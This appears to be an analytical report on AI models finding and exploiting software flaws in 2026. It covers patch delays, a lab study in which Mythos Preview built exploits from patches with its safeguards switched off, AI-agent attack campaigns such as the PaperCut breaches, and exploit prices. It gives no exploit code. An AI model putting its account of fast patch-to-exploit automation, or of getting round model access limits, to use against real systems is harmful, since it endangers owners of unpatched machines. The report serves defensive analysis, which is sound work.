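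Software makers can search new code before releasing it, an advantage that grows as prices fall. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, searching a set of recent changes cost about $34 on average and searching a whole program about $159, each with one fuzz target. At $34 each, searching the ten or so changes that curl accepts every day would cost about $120,000 a year. Most volunteer projects can't afford that, but it is a minor expense for a browser maker. At a tenth of the price, many more projects could do it, and attackers would find fewer new flaws.

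Published flaws also make searches cheaper for both sides. Starting from old bugs cut AFuzz's cost per new bug by almost 80%, and using old V8 bugs, it found 14 bugs in the engine of Apple's Safari browser and four new ones in Firefox's. Each fix in one product is therefore a cheap lead to flaws in similar products, whose makers benefit only if they follow it up before an attacker does.

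## How fast fixes are written and installed

Cheap searches for flaws help defenders only if fixes reach users before attackers exploit the flaws. After someone reports a flaw, it takes time for a developer to write a patch, for the software maker to release it, and for the owner of each system to install it.

### From report to patch

Anthropic's May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, as quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity bug found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. That average can include only bugs that already had a patch, and maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such bugs that Anthropic had reported. Even after 90 days, they had patched at most about a quarter of all the flaws reported by May, so the typical wait for a patch is probably more than three months.

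Of the 97 Glasswing flaws that maintainers had patched by then, 88 had a public identifier or advisory, according to a mailing-list post at the security project Openwall (2026). Maintainers had shipped fixes for the other nine without an advisory. An administrator who relies on advisories wouldn't know to install those updates quickly, but an attacker who reads the project's code could notice the change.

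### From patch to release

Open-source developers usually write their fixes in public, so attackers can see a fix before users can install it. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found a median of 19 days between the fix and the release that contained it for 18 Firefox security patches. For Copy Fail, the Linux flaw from the first section, the gap was 29 days.

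Mozilla has since moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If a fix is equally likely to be ready on any day, this cuts the average wait for the next update from about 15 days to between three and four.

Microsoft releases most Windows patches on the second Tuesday of each month and makes exceptions for the most critical flaws. A fix that just misses one date can wait four or five weeks. Outsiders can't see the corrected code during that time, so attackers can't learn about the flaw from it, but anyone who already knows about the flaw can still exploit it.

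### From release to installation

The best-known measure of patch installation comes from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study whose latest data run from October 2024 to November 2025. It tracks flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities at more than 13,000 organizations, according to CyberScoop. In a year, the median time to fix a listed flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43, and the share of listed flaws that organizations fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%. The median organization also had about 50% more listed flaws to patch than the 11 it had the year before.

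The 43-day median probably covers only the flaws that organizations finished fixing, which were 26% of those listed. It also doesn't measure how long the slowest machines take to patch. Suppose two companies each have 100 machines with the same flaw. One patches them all between day 40 and day 46. The other patches 51 by day 43 and never patches the rest. Both have a median of about 43 days, but two months later the first company would have no unpatched machines and the second would have 49.

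The median repair time also depends on what counts as fixed. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyzes more than a billion records that the security firm Qualys gave Verizon, and counts each affected machine separately. The median machine took nine days from detection to repair, the same as before. An organization can therefore patch many of its machines in the first two weeks and still need 43 days to reach the last one. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of affected machines were still unfixed, up from 27% a year earlier, and about 9%, or roughly 47 million cases, had no prospect of a fix.

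Abbasi blames the growing workload. Qualys counted 527 million cases of a listed flaw on a machine in 2025, up from 296 million in 2024 and 69 million in 2022. In a passage quoted by the security firm runZero, Verizon suggests that organizations may be near a limit on how fast they can fix flaws, because even the best fix only 30% to 40% of cases in the first week. Abbasi concludes that only automatic repair can close the gap.

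Qualys sells tools for this work, and its figures look better over a longer period. About 45% of cases were still open after four weeks in 2022, so organizations did better in 2025 with nearly eight times as many cases. But attackers benefit from the number of unpatched machines, not the percentage, and that number more than doubled in the last year, from about 80 million to 184 million.

These data show that many organizations were already falling behind on patching before the surge of model-found flaws in 2026. They can't show how organizations cope with that surge, because they end before Anthropic gave anyone outside the company access to Mythos Preview. Patching also matters more than it did. Verizon found that attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches, more than by any other route. runZero points out that the other 69% began some other way, so faster patching would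 not have stopped them.

### Fast and slow systems

Browsers are among the fastest software to update. Firefox downloads fixes in the background, and the user only has to restart it. Xiao and colleagues report that Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations, takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organization's devices and forces a restart on day 11.

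Some organizations predict which flaws attackers will target and patch them before CISA lists them as exploited. According to Abbasi, they dealt with 63.7 million cases this way in 2025, 30% more than the year before. The total number of cases grew faster, so the share dealt with this way fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

Industrial controllers, medical devices and internet-connected appliances are among the slowest systems to be patched. The usual reasons, according to Xiao and colleagues, are that owners can stop the equipment only during fixed maintenance windows, that only the vendor can change its software, or that a contract guarantees it stays running. If a factory stops its line twice a year, a new patch waits three months on average. A product that its maker no longer supports normally gets no patch, so the owner has to replace it or cut it off from the network.

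Slow patching extends beyond special equipment. Tenable, which contributed data to Verizon's report, found that more than half of the affected machines were still unpatched in nearly every product category, with development tools the worst (Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026)). Such surveys cover only machines that somebody scans, so they probably underrepresent neglected devices.

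### How fast a model can exploit a patched flaw

In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues published measurements of how quickly Anthropic's models could build working exploits for flaws that already had a patch. They tested the models on the 18 Firefox patches, all for the browser's JavaScript engine, and on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026. The Windows flaws all let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine, and they came out after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have learned about them in training. Each model had three attempts at each flaw.

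| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patched flaws tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. These times come from the fastest attempt at each flaw, so a single attempt would usually take longer. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each.

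The researchers switched off the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public models. They also tested Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own, so the exploits did not have to bypass the browser's other defenses. On Windows, the model did have to defeat protections built into the kernel.

Even so, the exploits came much faster than the updates. The first Firefox exploit was ready within an hour of the fix, 18 days before Mozilla released the version containing the fix. On Windows, Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before Autopatch delivered the update to any device.

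Xiao and colleagues caution that an attacker who has built an exploit still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, which takes time and money. They also conclude that one person with no special expertise can now turn a month's worth of patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. Their results don't fully support this. Mythos Preview failed to exploit 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, and the eight successes cost far more than a few thousand dollars. Experts had prepared the test environment, and Anthropic had not released the model to the public.

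The study gives stronger evidence against relying on forecasts of which flaws will be exploited. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and administrators often use such ratings to decide what can wait. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 flaws and five of the other seven, so a low rating did not mean a flaw was harder for the model to trigger. The model also built a full exploit for a flaw rated unlikely.

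### What a faster exploit changes

Suppose a software maker releases a patch on day 0, half of all systems have it by day 43, and owners keep installing it at the same steady rate. The share of systems still unpatched on day t is then

2^(−t/43).

A system is exposed from the day attackers have an exploit until the day its owner installs the patch. The table compares an exploit that takes 30 days to develop with one that takes a day.

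| | Exploit ready on day 30 | Exploit ready on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems unpatched when the exploit is ready | 62% | 98% |
| Systems unpatched on day 43 | 50% | 50% |
| Average exposure per system | 38 days | 61 days |
| Exposure of a system patched on day 14 | None | 13 days |
| Exposure of a system patched on day 200 | 170 days | 199 days |

The exploit arrives 30 times sooner, but average exposure rises by only about 60%, because most exposure comes from systems whose owners wait months to patch. No system's exposure can grow by more than 29 days. The change is biggest for fairly careful owners. Those who patch within two weeks used to be safe but no longer are, while those who take 200 days were already exposed.

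Average exposure could return to 38 days if the median patching time fell from 43 days to about 27. To protect as many systems before the exploit exists as in the slower case, the median would have to fall to about a day and a half, which most organizations can't achieve.

The steady rate is a simplification. In real data, more systems are never patched, which makes the average exposure higher and the percentage increase smaller. Exposure also doesn't always lead to damage, since attackers never use most flaws. For open-source software, exposure can begin when a fix becomes public, before the update is released. If attackers had an exploit one day after a typical Firefox fix became public, every user would be exposed for 18 days before an update was available.

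### CISA's three-day target

On 10 June 2026, two days after Anthropic published the study, CISA (2026) ordered US civilian federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws faster and let the others wait. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the text of the order, gives as one reason that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch and its exploitation. The deadline for each flaw depends on four questions:

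- Can outsiders reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether someone has already broken in. The other deadlines run up to 60 days, and some low-risk flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

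The three-day deadline is far shorter than current practice, but it applies to few flaws. Flaws in the KEV catalog have already been used in attacks, so the deadline limits the damage but can't prevent the first attacks. CISA recommends applying critical patches within 24 hours of a listing. As models improve, attackers may be able to automate more exploits, which would bring more flaws under the shorter deadlines.

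Agencies have 180 days to comply, until 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for the US government, set the same date for its own matching rules. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether agencies can meet the target.

### Whether models speed up repair too

Models can write a patch in minutes, and the leading ones repaired more than 80% of crashes in laboratory tests. Some companies already use them at scale. devtake, summarizing Anthropic's May update, reports that users of Anthropic's Claude Security patched 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Open-source maintainers had patched only 97 Glasswing flaws by then. Claude Security's users probably work on their own code, so they don't have to wait for a volunteer to accept a fix.

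But a patch can pass its tests and be wrong, as the expert review of patches for the AI Cyber Challenge flaws showed, so someone who knows the code still has to check each one.

Suppose a maintainer spends three hours writing a fix and two hours checking and releasing it. If a model does all the writing, the maintainer can handle two and a half times as many fixes. Security reports at curl rose to four or five times their 2024 rate, so the backlog would still grow even at that pace. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes the same problem across the industry, with backlogs forcing reporting programs such as curl's to close.

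Automatic installation could do more for ordinary computers. Xiao and colleagues say that monthly releases and rollouts over several weeks are now too slow to keep up with attackers. But software makers stage rollouts so that a faulty update breaks a few machines instead of all of them, and this precaution becomes more valuable if models write more of the patches and some are subtly wrong. Skipping it makes the most sense for software such as browsers, where a restart causes little disruption and the maker can quickly ship a correction, and the least sense for hospital devices and factory controllers, which also have the longest delays.

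### Proving that flaws are absent

Defenders would have less to patch if software contained fewer flaws. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in memory-safe languages such as Rust and adding defenses that block whole types of exploits. Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee by using a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property for every possible input. Until recently, such proofs took experts years to write, so few projects had them.

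Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library, far more than anyone could read. People don't have to read them, because a computer checks each step, but they do have to make sure that the property being proved is the right one.

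EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs concern code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design, and use a model of Linux running on it. Most personal computers and phones use other processors, so the proofs don't directly cover the versions that run on them.

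Like fuzzing, the proofs don't cover most logic flaws or any code that the test programs never reach. Developers also keep changing their code, so each new version needs a new or updated proof.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI lowers the cost of verification enough, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw. Formal verification is Galois' business, and for now the argument applies mainly to memory errors in code that developers can afford to verify. But unlike a patch, a proof gives attackers no clue to a flaw, which favors defenders. Owners still have to install the verified version, but then they need no further patches for the flaws that the proof rules out.

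## What attackers have been seen to do

In Anthropic's laboratory tests, a model turned some new patches into working exploits within hours. Records of real attacks show whether criminals and state hackers now do the same, and whether they exploit more flaws than before.

Two counts from 2026 seem to disagree about how sharply exploitation is rising. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found 495 flaws with new evidence of attacks in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published CVEs grew by 45%, so attackers exploited a smaller share of the flaws available to them. Google's researchers, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Markovic (2026), in *The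 vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

### Two ways of counting

| | VulnCheck | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to June 2026 | January to August 2026 |
| Exploited flaws | 495 | 141 |
| Average per month | About 83 | About 18 |
| Earlier average per month | About 75 (second half of 2025) | About 11 (all of 2025) |
| Growth | 10% | About two thirds |
| Flaws included | Any flaw with its first evidence of attacks in the period | Apparently only flaws that became public in the period |

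VulnCheck's monthly count is almost five times Google's, partly because it includes old flaws that attackers have only now started to use. Google appears to leave these out. Markovic reports that attackers exploited one in 431 of the flaws disclosed this year. With 141 exploited flaws, that implies about 61,000 disclosures, roughly the number of CVEs published by the end of August.

The two organizations also hear about different attacks. VulnCheck draws on many sources, 79 of which were the first to report an attack on at least one of its 495 flaws. Patchstack, a firm that protects WordPress websites, was first for 70 flaws, more than any other source. A third of the flaws were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and most of those were in WordPress plugins. Google Threat Intelligence Group says its study of zero-days in 2025 drew on its own research and reliable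 public reports. Google's investigators probably see more break-ins at large organizations and fewer attacks on small websites.

VulnCheck's and Google's counts grew at very different rates but by similar numbers of flaws. VulnCheck's 10% growth is about 45 extra flaws in six months, or seven or eight a month, and Google's count also grew by about seven a month. The same new attacks could therefore explain both results, although nobody has published a flaw-by-flaw comparison of the two lists.

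VulnCheck's data also end in June, so they don't cover August. Google recorded 22 zero-days that month, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month so far in 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. Without August, the 2026 average would be between 9 and 10, so the rise in Google's data over the first seven months was also small. Chance alone would rarely produce 22 in a month, but attackers sometimes use several flaws in one campaign, so a few campaigns could account for much of the jump.

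### More known flaws in use

Google's researchers think that most of the growth comes from N-days. They suggest that attackers may find it easier to analyze patches and disclosures with AI tools than to discover new zero-days (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Google*). There is some direct evidence that attackers do this. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a North Korean group had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze published flaws and check exploits for them.

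The monthly averages only partly support the researchers' view. The average for exploited zero-days rose by about three and the average for N-days by about four, so N-days account for slightly more than half of the growth. N-days grew faster, from fewer than three a month to between six and seven. But attackers without AI would also have had more N-days to choose from, because monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Disclosures for the year had passed 67,000 by late September, and experts expected about 96,000 by the end of December.

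The growth was concentrated in the most dangerous flaws. Google rates the risk of each flaw, and the number of exploited flaws it rated High rose from 28 in 2025 (about two a month) to 75 in the first eight months of 2026 (about nine a month). The number of other exploited flaws stayed at about eight a month. A general increase in attackers' activity would probably have raised both numbers.

Monthly disclosures of High-rated flaws also rose, from 131 in January to 350 in August, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. Google attributes this to more software makers being affected and to a few makers disclosing many flaws at once. If the rise was steady, about 1,900 High-rated flaws became public in the eight months, and attackers used roughly one in 26 of them, compared with one in 900 of the rest. Attackers' preference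 for High-rated flaws is unsurprising, because Google gives that rating to flaws that can be exploited reliably, on a wide scale and without major obstacles.

### Whether attackers use the flaws that AI finds

Garrity combined Anthropic's disclosures with a Berkeley research group's tracker and counted 1,061 flaws found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. Garrity compared this with the general rate of 1.4% and concluded that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to be attacked. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* reported the same conclusion.

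The two percentages measure different things, however. The 1.4% is the number of newly exploited flaws, including old ones, divided by the number of CVEs published in the same period. The 1.3% is the share of a fixed group of AI-found flaws that came under attack. A better comparison for that group is other recently published flaws. About 200 of the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in the first half of 2026, or 0.6%, came under attack within 31 days, and Mosk found a rate of about 1% after two to three months. By this comparison, AI-found flaws may be slightly more likely to be attacked, but 14 cases are too few to tell. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, and some of the AI-found flaws may have been public for longer.

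Google compared the flaws that AI had probably found with the rest:

| | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Lets an attacker run code on the machine remotely | 50% | 26% |
| Rated Low | 39% | 69% |
| Rated Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Any higher rating | About 3% | About 3% |

AI-found flaws are clearly more serious on average, but only because more of them are rated Medium instead of Low. Only about 3% of AI-found flaws, and about 3% of other flaws, are rated higher than Medium, and attackers use those flaws most. This helps explain why Google finds AI-found flaws more serious while VulnCheck finds little difference in how often attackers use them.

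Google's researchers think the profile largely reflects how people use the tools, since research programs point AI agents at critical infrastructure. They also warn that public data undercount AI-found flaws, because CVE records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE.

In one case, a defender's discovery helped attackers. The firm Hacktron's AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which companies use to manage their machines. Google saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven days. The attackers stole data and installed malicious software. Mascellino reports that Google regards such cases as an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

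These exploitation rates help estimate how often attacks follow a disclosure (d in the formula from the first section), but they don't show how often attackers would have used the flaws without one (q). A low exploitation rate could mean that defenders removed dangerous flaws in time, or that attackers never had much interest in them.

### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure, or in some studies its patch, to its first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, calculated an average of 63 days for 2018 and 2019. Its figure for 2025 was minus seven days, according to *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026).

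Czarniak takes this to mean that attackers often exploit flaws a week before a patch exists. That doesn't follow from an average, because a few extreme cases can shift the average a lot. Suppose attackers use one flaw 200 days before its patch, and nine others 1, 2, 5, 8, 10, 14, 20, 30 and 40 days after theirs. The mean is minus seven days, although attackers used nine of the ten flaws after the patch. The median, or midpoint of the list, is plus nine days.

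The mean time to exploit can also fall without attackers getting faster. If a software maker takes an extra month to patch a zero-day, the time to exploit for that flaw falls by a month.

The median time from a CVE's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026 in VulnCheck's data. VulnCheck's figure is much higher than Mandiant's, partly because it includes flaws that attackers began exploiting months or years after publication.

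The fall in the median from 120 to 80 days depends on a small number of flaws. Half of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, about 248, came under attack within 80 days, about 200 of them within the first 31. That leaves only about 50 between day 31 and day 80, so a couple of dozen more or fewer can move the median by weeks. The number exploited within 31 days hardly changed, at 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 and about 200 in 2026. The share that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%.

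Language models can't explain most of the long-term decline. Mandiant's average had already fallen to five days for 2023, a drop of 58 days out of the 70 between its first and latest figures. As late as June 2025, the best agent in the CyberGym test could trigger only 11.9% of known flaws, even with a description of each. Models may have contributed to the more recent changes.

### Attacks that used models

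In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group disclosed the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminal groups planned to use it against many targets at once. The flaw let someone with a valid password skip the second login step in a popular open-source administration tool. Google told the software's maker, which issued a patch. Google thinks its intervention may have prevented the attacks. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the attackers also made errors that probably hindered them.

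Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which had a textbook layout, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score for the flaw. A criminal would have little reason to add these, so they are good evidence that a model wrote the script. They are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google says it has high confidence that a model helped with both. The type of flaw fits this conclusion, because the developer had written a mistaken exception into the login rules, and a fuzzer would miss a logic flaw like this.

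The best-documented campaign targeted PaperCut, which organizations use to manage printing. PaperCut issued emergency patches on 27 August 2026, when other attackers were already exploiting the flaws. According to SC Media, another attacker began developing exploits with AI four days later and eventually used hundreds of agents. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex agent software and used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

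According to GreyNoise, a firm that monitors attacks across the internet, the attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on a real victim's machine in just under four hours, and gained full control of a victim's network two hours later. Once the full campaign began, the attacker compromised at least 11 organizations in 26 seconds. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) gives the total as 440 servers in 48 countries.

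Attackers have long used ordinary scripts to exploit one flaw on many machines, so the short preparation time is more remarkable than the number of victims. At the steady patching rate assumed in the previous section, 94% of systems would still be unpatched four days after a patch's release. An attacker who needs only hours to prepare would therefore find nearly every system still unpatched.

The attacker was much less successful after breaking in. GreyNoise saw the attacker take full control of the network at only 12 of the victim organizations, about 3%. This supports the argument that an exploit is only one step of an attack and that defenders can still stop the later steps. But at one American high school, the attacker went from first access to full control in seven minutes, too fast for most organizations to respond. The attacker also tried to avoid victims in 28 countries but sometimes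 failed.

On 8 September, Google had not yet seen attackers run a whole attack autonomously, according to CyberInsider. By 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found the first case of attackers automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws with no human involved. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the system used new patches for popular web applications to find the flaws those patches fixed, then wrote and launched exploits. Anthropic's models did something similar in the laboratory.

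The evidence came from a server that the attackers had left exposed. It held data stolen from victims, and a note in Russian described the system as a pilot. The server also held ordinary attack scripts, so the attackers may have used those to steal some of the data. The case shows that criminals have built such a system, but it is weak evidence of how well the system works.

Google also saw several groups use open-source AI tools made for security testing. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used one of them since at least August against organizations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. These tools are fast but easy to detect because they leave many traces, although Google expects them to become stealthier. Defenders also face many AI-written exploits that don't work, despite claims that they do.

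According to Google's statement in Markovic, the basic methods of these attacks have not changed. Attackers still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, but AI tools let them exploit these weaknesses faster and on a larger scale. The automated system from the November case could use several leading models as well as local ones.

Apart from the May exploit, these cases came after the period that VulnCheck studied. Garrity's judgment that AI's impact had been "real but modest" was reasonable for the first half of 2026, but the evidence of AI-assisted attacks is much stronger from August on.

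### What attack records miss

No organization sees all attacks. VulnCheck runs decoy systems on the internet to catch attackers, and these recorded attacks on only 61 of the 495 flaws it lists as exploited. CISA's own catalog had only 12 of those 61. Decoys are good at catching attackers who try every machine they can reach, but they rarely catch a spy who targets one ministry. Attack records therefore probably miss careful attackers more often than careless ones.

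The same problem affects evidence of AI use. Google recognized the May exploit by the comments in its code and found the November system on an exposed server. The security firm Blackpoint learned about the PaperCut attacker's methods from files in an exposed directory. An attacker who deletes a model's comments and protects the server leaves much less evidence. VulnCheck and Google don't record whether AI helped with the attacks they count, so nobody knows how many of the 495 or the 141 flaws attackers exploited with a model's help.

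Google warns that its zero-day counts may change as researchers discover past incidents, and Garrity notes that evidence of exploitation often appears well after a CVE. Researchers have had less time to uncover attacks from 2026 than from 2025, so the true growth is probably larger than the current figures show. But better detection would make growth look larger than it is, because researchers would record attacks in 2026 that they would have missed a year earlier.

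The number of exploited flaws also does not measure the number of victims. Other attackers had exploited the PaperCut flaws before the AI-assisted campaign began, so its 395 victims added nothing to that count. Testing Murphy and Stone's prediction of more victims among neglected organizations would therefore require regular counts of victims by size and type of organization, but many victims never report an attack or even notice it.

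### Who has the models

Project Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview in April 2026, before attackers had a comparable model. If leading Chinese models lag by four to seven months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated, attackers could have got one between August and November. The PaperCut campaign and Google's discovery of the automated system fall in that period, but they are weak evidence that the defenders' head start has ended, because the attacks mostly used known weaknesses, and exploiting those doesn't require a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

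The delays described in the previous section use up much of a head start. If a maintainer takes 90 days to patch a flaw and half of all systems install the fix within another 43 days, the fix takes 133 days to reach half of the systems. With a lead of seven months, or about 210 days, defenders would have to find the flaw in the first 77 days for the fix to reach half of the systems before the lead ends. With a lead of four months, even the fix for a flaw found on the first day would not reach half of them in time. Browser makers can do much better because they patch and update faster.

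Limiting access to a model also works only if attackers can't get around the limit. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers get anonymous access to premium models through intermediary services, create accounts automatically and abuse free trials. These methods work better against models that anyone can sign up for than against those whose developers admit only a short list of known partners.

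Garrity thinks giving defenders access to more advanced models will probably help them more than it helps attackers, because defenders can find flaws first. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) also expects AI to make code harder to exploit eventually, but warns of a critical window of risk during the transition. deSouza is an executive at Google Cloud, which sells security services to companies worried about that risk.

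The main uncertainty is whether attackers need the strongest models. They may need them to find zero-days in well-tested software, in which case restricting access gives defenders time to find the flaws first. A cheap open-weight model and a published patch can be enough to exploit N-days, as in the PaperCut campaign. Every flaw that defenders find and fix during their head start becomes an N-day, which attackers with weaker models can use against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

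## What exploit prices and bug bounties show

Attack records leave out undetected exploits, but buyers still pay for many of them, so prices could reflect changes that don't appear in the records. If language models made usable exploits plentiful, competition among sellers should lower prices, unless demand also rose or targets became harder to attack.

### Who buys, and what they get

Governments buy exploits for spying and police work, either directly from developers or through brokers who resell them. Spyware makers build exploits into products they sell to governments, and criminals trade exploits on underground forums. Software makers buy reports of flaws in their own products through bug bounties.

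The most expensive products are exploit chains, which combine several flaws to get past all of a target's defenses. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* explains that buyers pay most for chains that are exclusive, reliable, hard to detect and need no action by the victim. A bounty pays only for a report with enough evidence to fix the flaw, so the same flaw can be worth far more to a spy agency than to the software's maker.

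Offers for one exploit can also differ widely. In 2007, two US government agencies offered the researcher Charlie Miller $10,000 and $80,000 for the same Linux exploit. He sold it for $50,000 because the higher offer depended on the exploit working on a particular version of Linux. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation with no named author, cites Miller's own account for this example.

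*Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) found that US agencies insist on accuracy and stealth, which pushes them toward expensive zero-days, while China uses shorter contracts and keeps using exploits after a patch exists. An exploit's price is a poor guide to the damage it can do. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* argues that exploits for edge devices, which connect private networks to the internet, are cheap for the access they provide.

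### The public price lists

In November 2015 the broker Zerodium became the first to publish a detailed price list, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices*. The table shows the highest advertised prices for phone exploits since then.

| Date | Broker | Highest advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 for iPhone, briefly $1 million |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million for iPhone |
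| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million for iPhone |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million for iPhone or Android |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2.5 million for Android |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million for iPhone or Android |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $9 million for a chain delivered by text message |

The Crowdfense figures come from SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Zerodium's top iPhone price quadrupled in just over three years (about 55% a year), and Crowdfense's top price tripled in five (about 25% a year). Nearly all of this growth came before language models could find flaws in real software, so a further rise would not be a sign of their influence.

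Experts disagreed about why exploit prices were rising. Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* attributed Zerodium's January 2019 price increases to both growing demand and harder targets. In Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves*, one expert stressed that governments can afford to buy exploits for their own use, while others blamed a shortage of usable exploits. 9to5Mac's *iOS and Android security is driving up the price* also cited Russia's war in Ukraine as a reason for the rising price of WhatsApp exploits.

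Prices have also fallen for reasons other than AI. In September 2019 Zerodium cut its price for iPhone exploits that need one click from the victim, citing "market trends" (Paganini, 2019). The cut probably applied only to these exploits. CERT-EU (2019) described it as a $500,000 cut in the top iPhone price, to $2 million, but Zerodium was already offering $2 million for the best iPhone exploits in January.

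### What sellers receive

An advertised maximum is weak evidence of what exploits sell for. Crowdfense's 2024 offers ran from $10,000 to $9 million, and it priced incomplete exploit chains case by case, according to Security Affairs. A high maximum also attracts sellers and costs the broker nothing until someone delivers an exploit. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, raised its top offer from $200,000 to $20 million, attributing the increase to high demand (SecurityWeek). *Confirmed Historical Prices* classifies the $20 million as an offer, not a sale.

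The best recent evidence of real prices comes from a criminal case. Peter Williams, an executive at the US contractor Trenchant, stole at least eight exploit components from the company and sold them to Operation Zero between 2022 and 2025. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives the terms of three contracts:

- about $240,000 for the first exploit, in 2022
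- $2 million for one tool, in December 2023
- $500,000 in June 2025, of which $300,000 was due first and the rest in two later payments

The $2 million matched a price that Operation Zero had advertised three months earlier, so some advertised prices are real. But the contracts promised up to $4 million in total, and Williams received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The later payments generally depended on the exploit continuing to work, so how much of the headline price a seller receives depends partly on how long the flaw stays unpatched.

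*Confirmed Historical Prices* estimates that brokers pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximums. It supports this by comparing Operation Zero's $20 million offer with the average of about $162,000 that Williams received per component. The comparison is unfair because the offer was for complete phone exploit chains, while Williams sold stolen components. Leaked records from the Italian spyware maker Hacking Team are more useful. They show that it paid $80,500 for an exploit listed at $100,000 and $95,000 for one listed at $150,000.

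### Prices in 2026

None of the public price data from 2026 shows an effect of language models. In May 2026, Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* reported asking prices of $105,000 for a WordPress exploit and $200,000 for one against Microsoft's Exchange email server. The sellers are anonymous, and nobody has confirmed that either exploit works or was sold. An older study, Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*, found that forum buyers typically offered $2,000 for N-day exploits and over $10,000 for zero-days. That study covered all kinds of software, so the two sets of figures don't show a trend.

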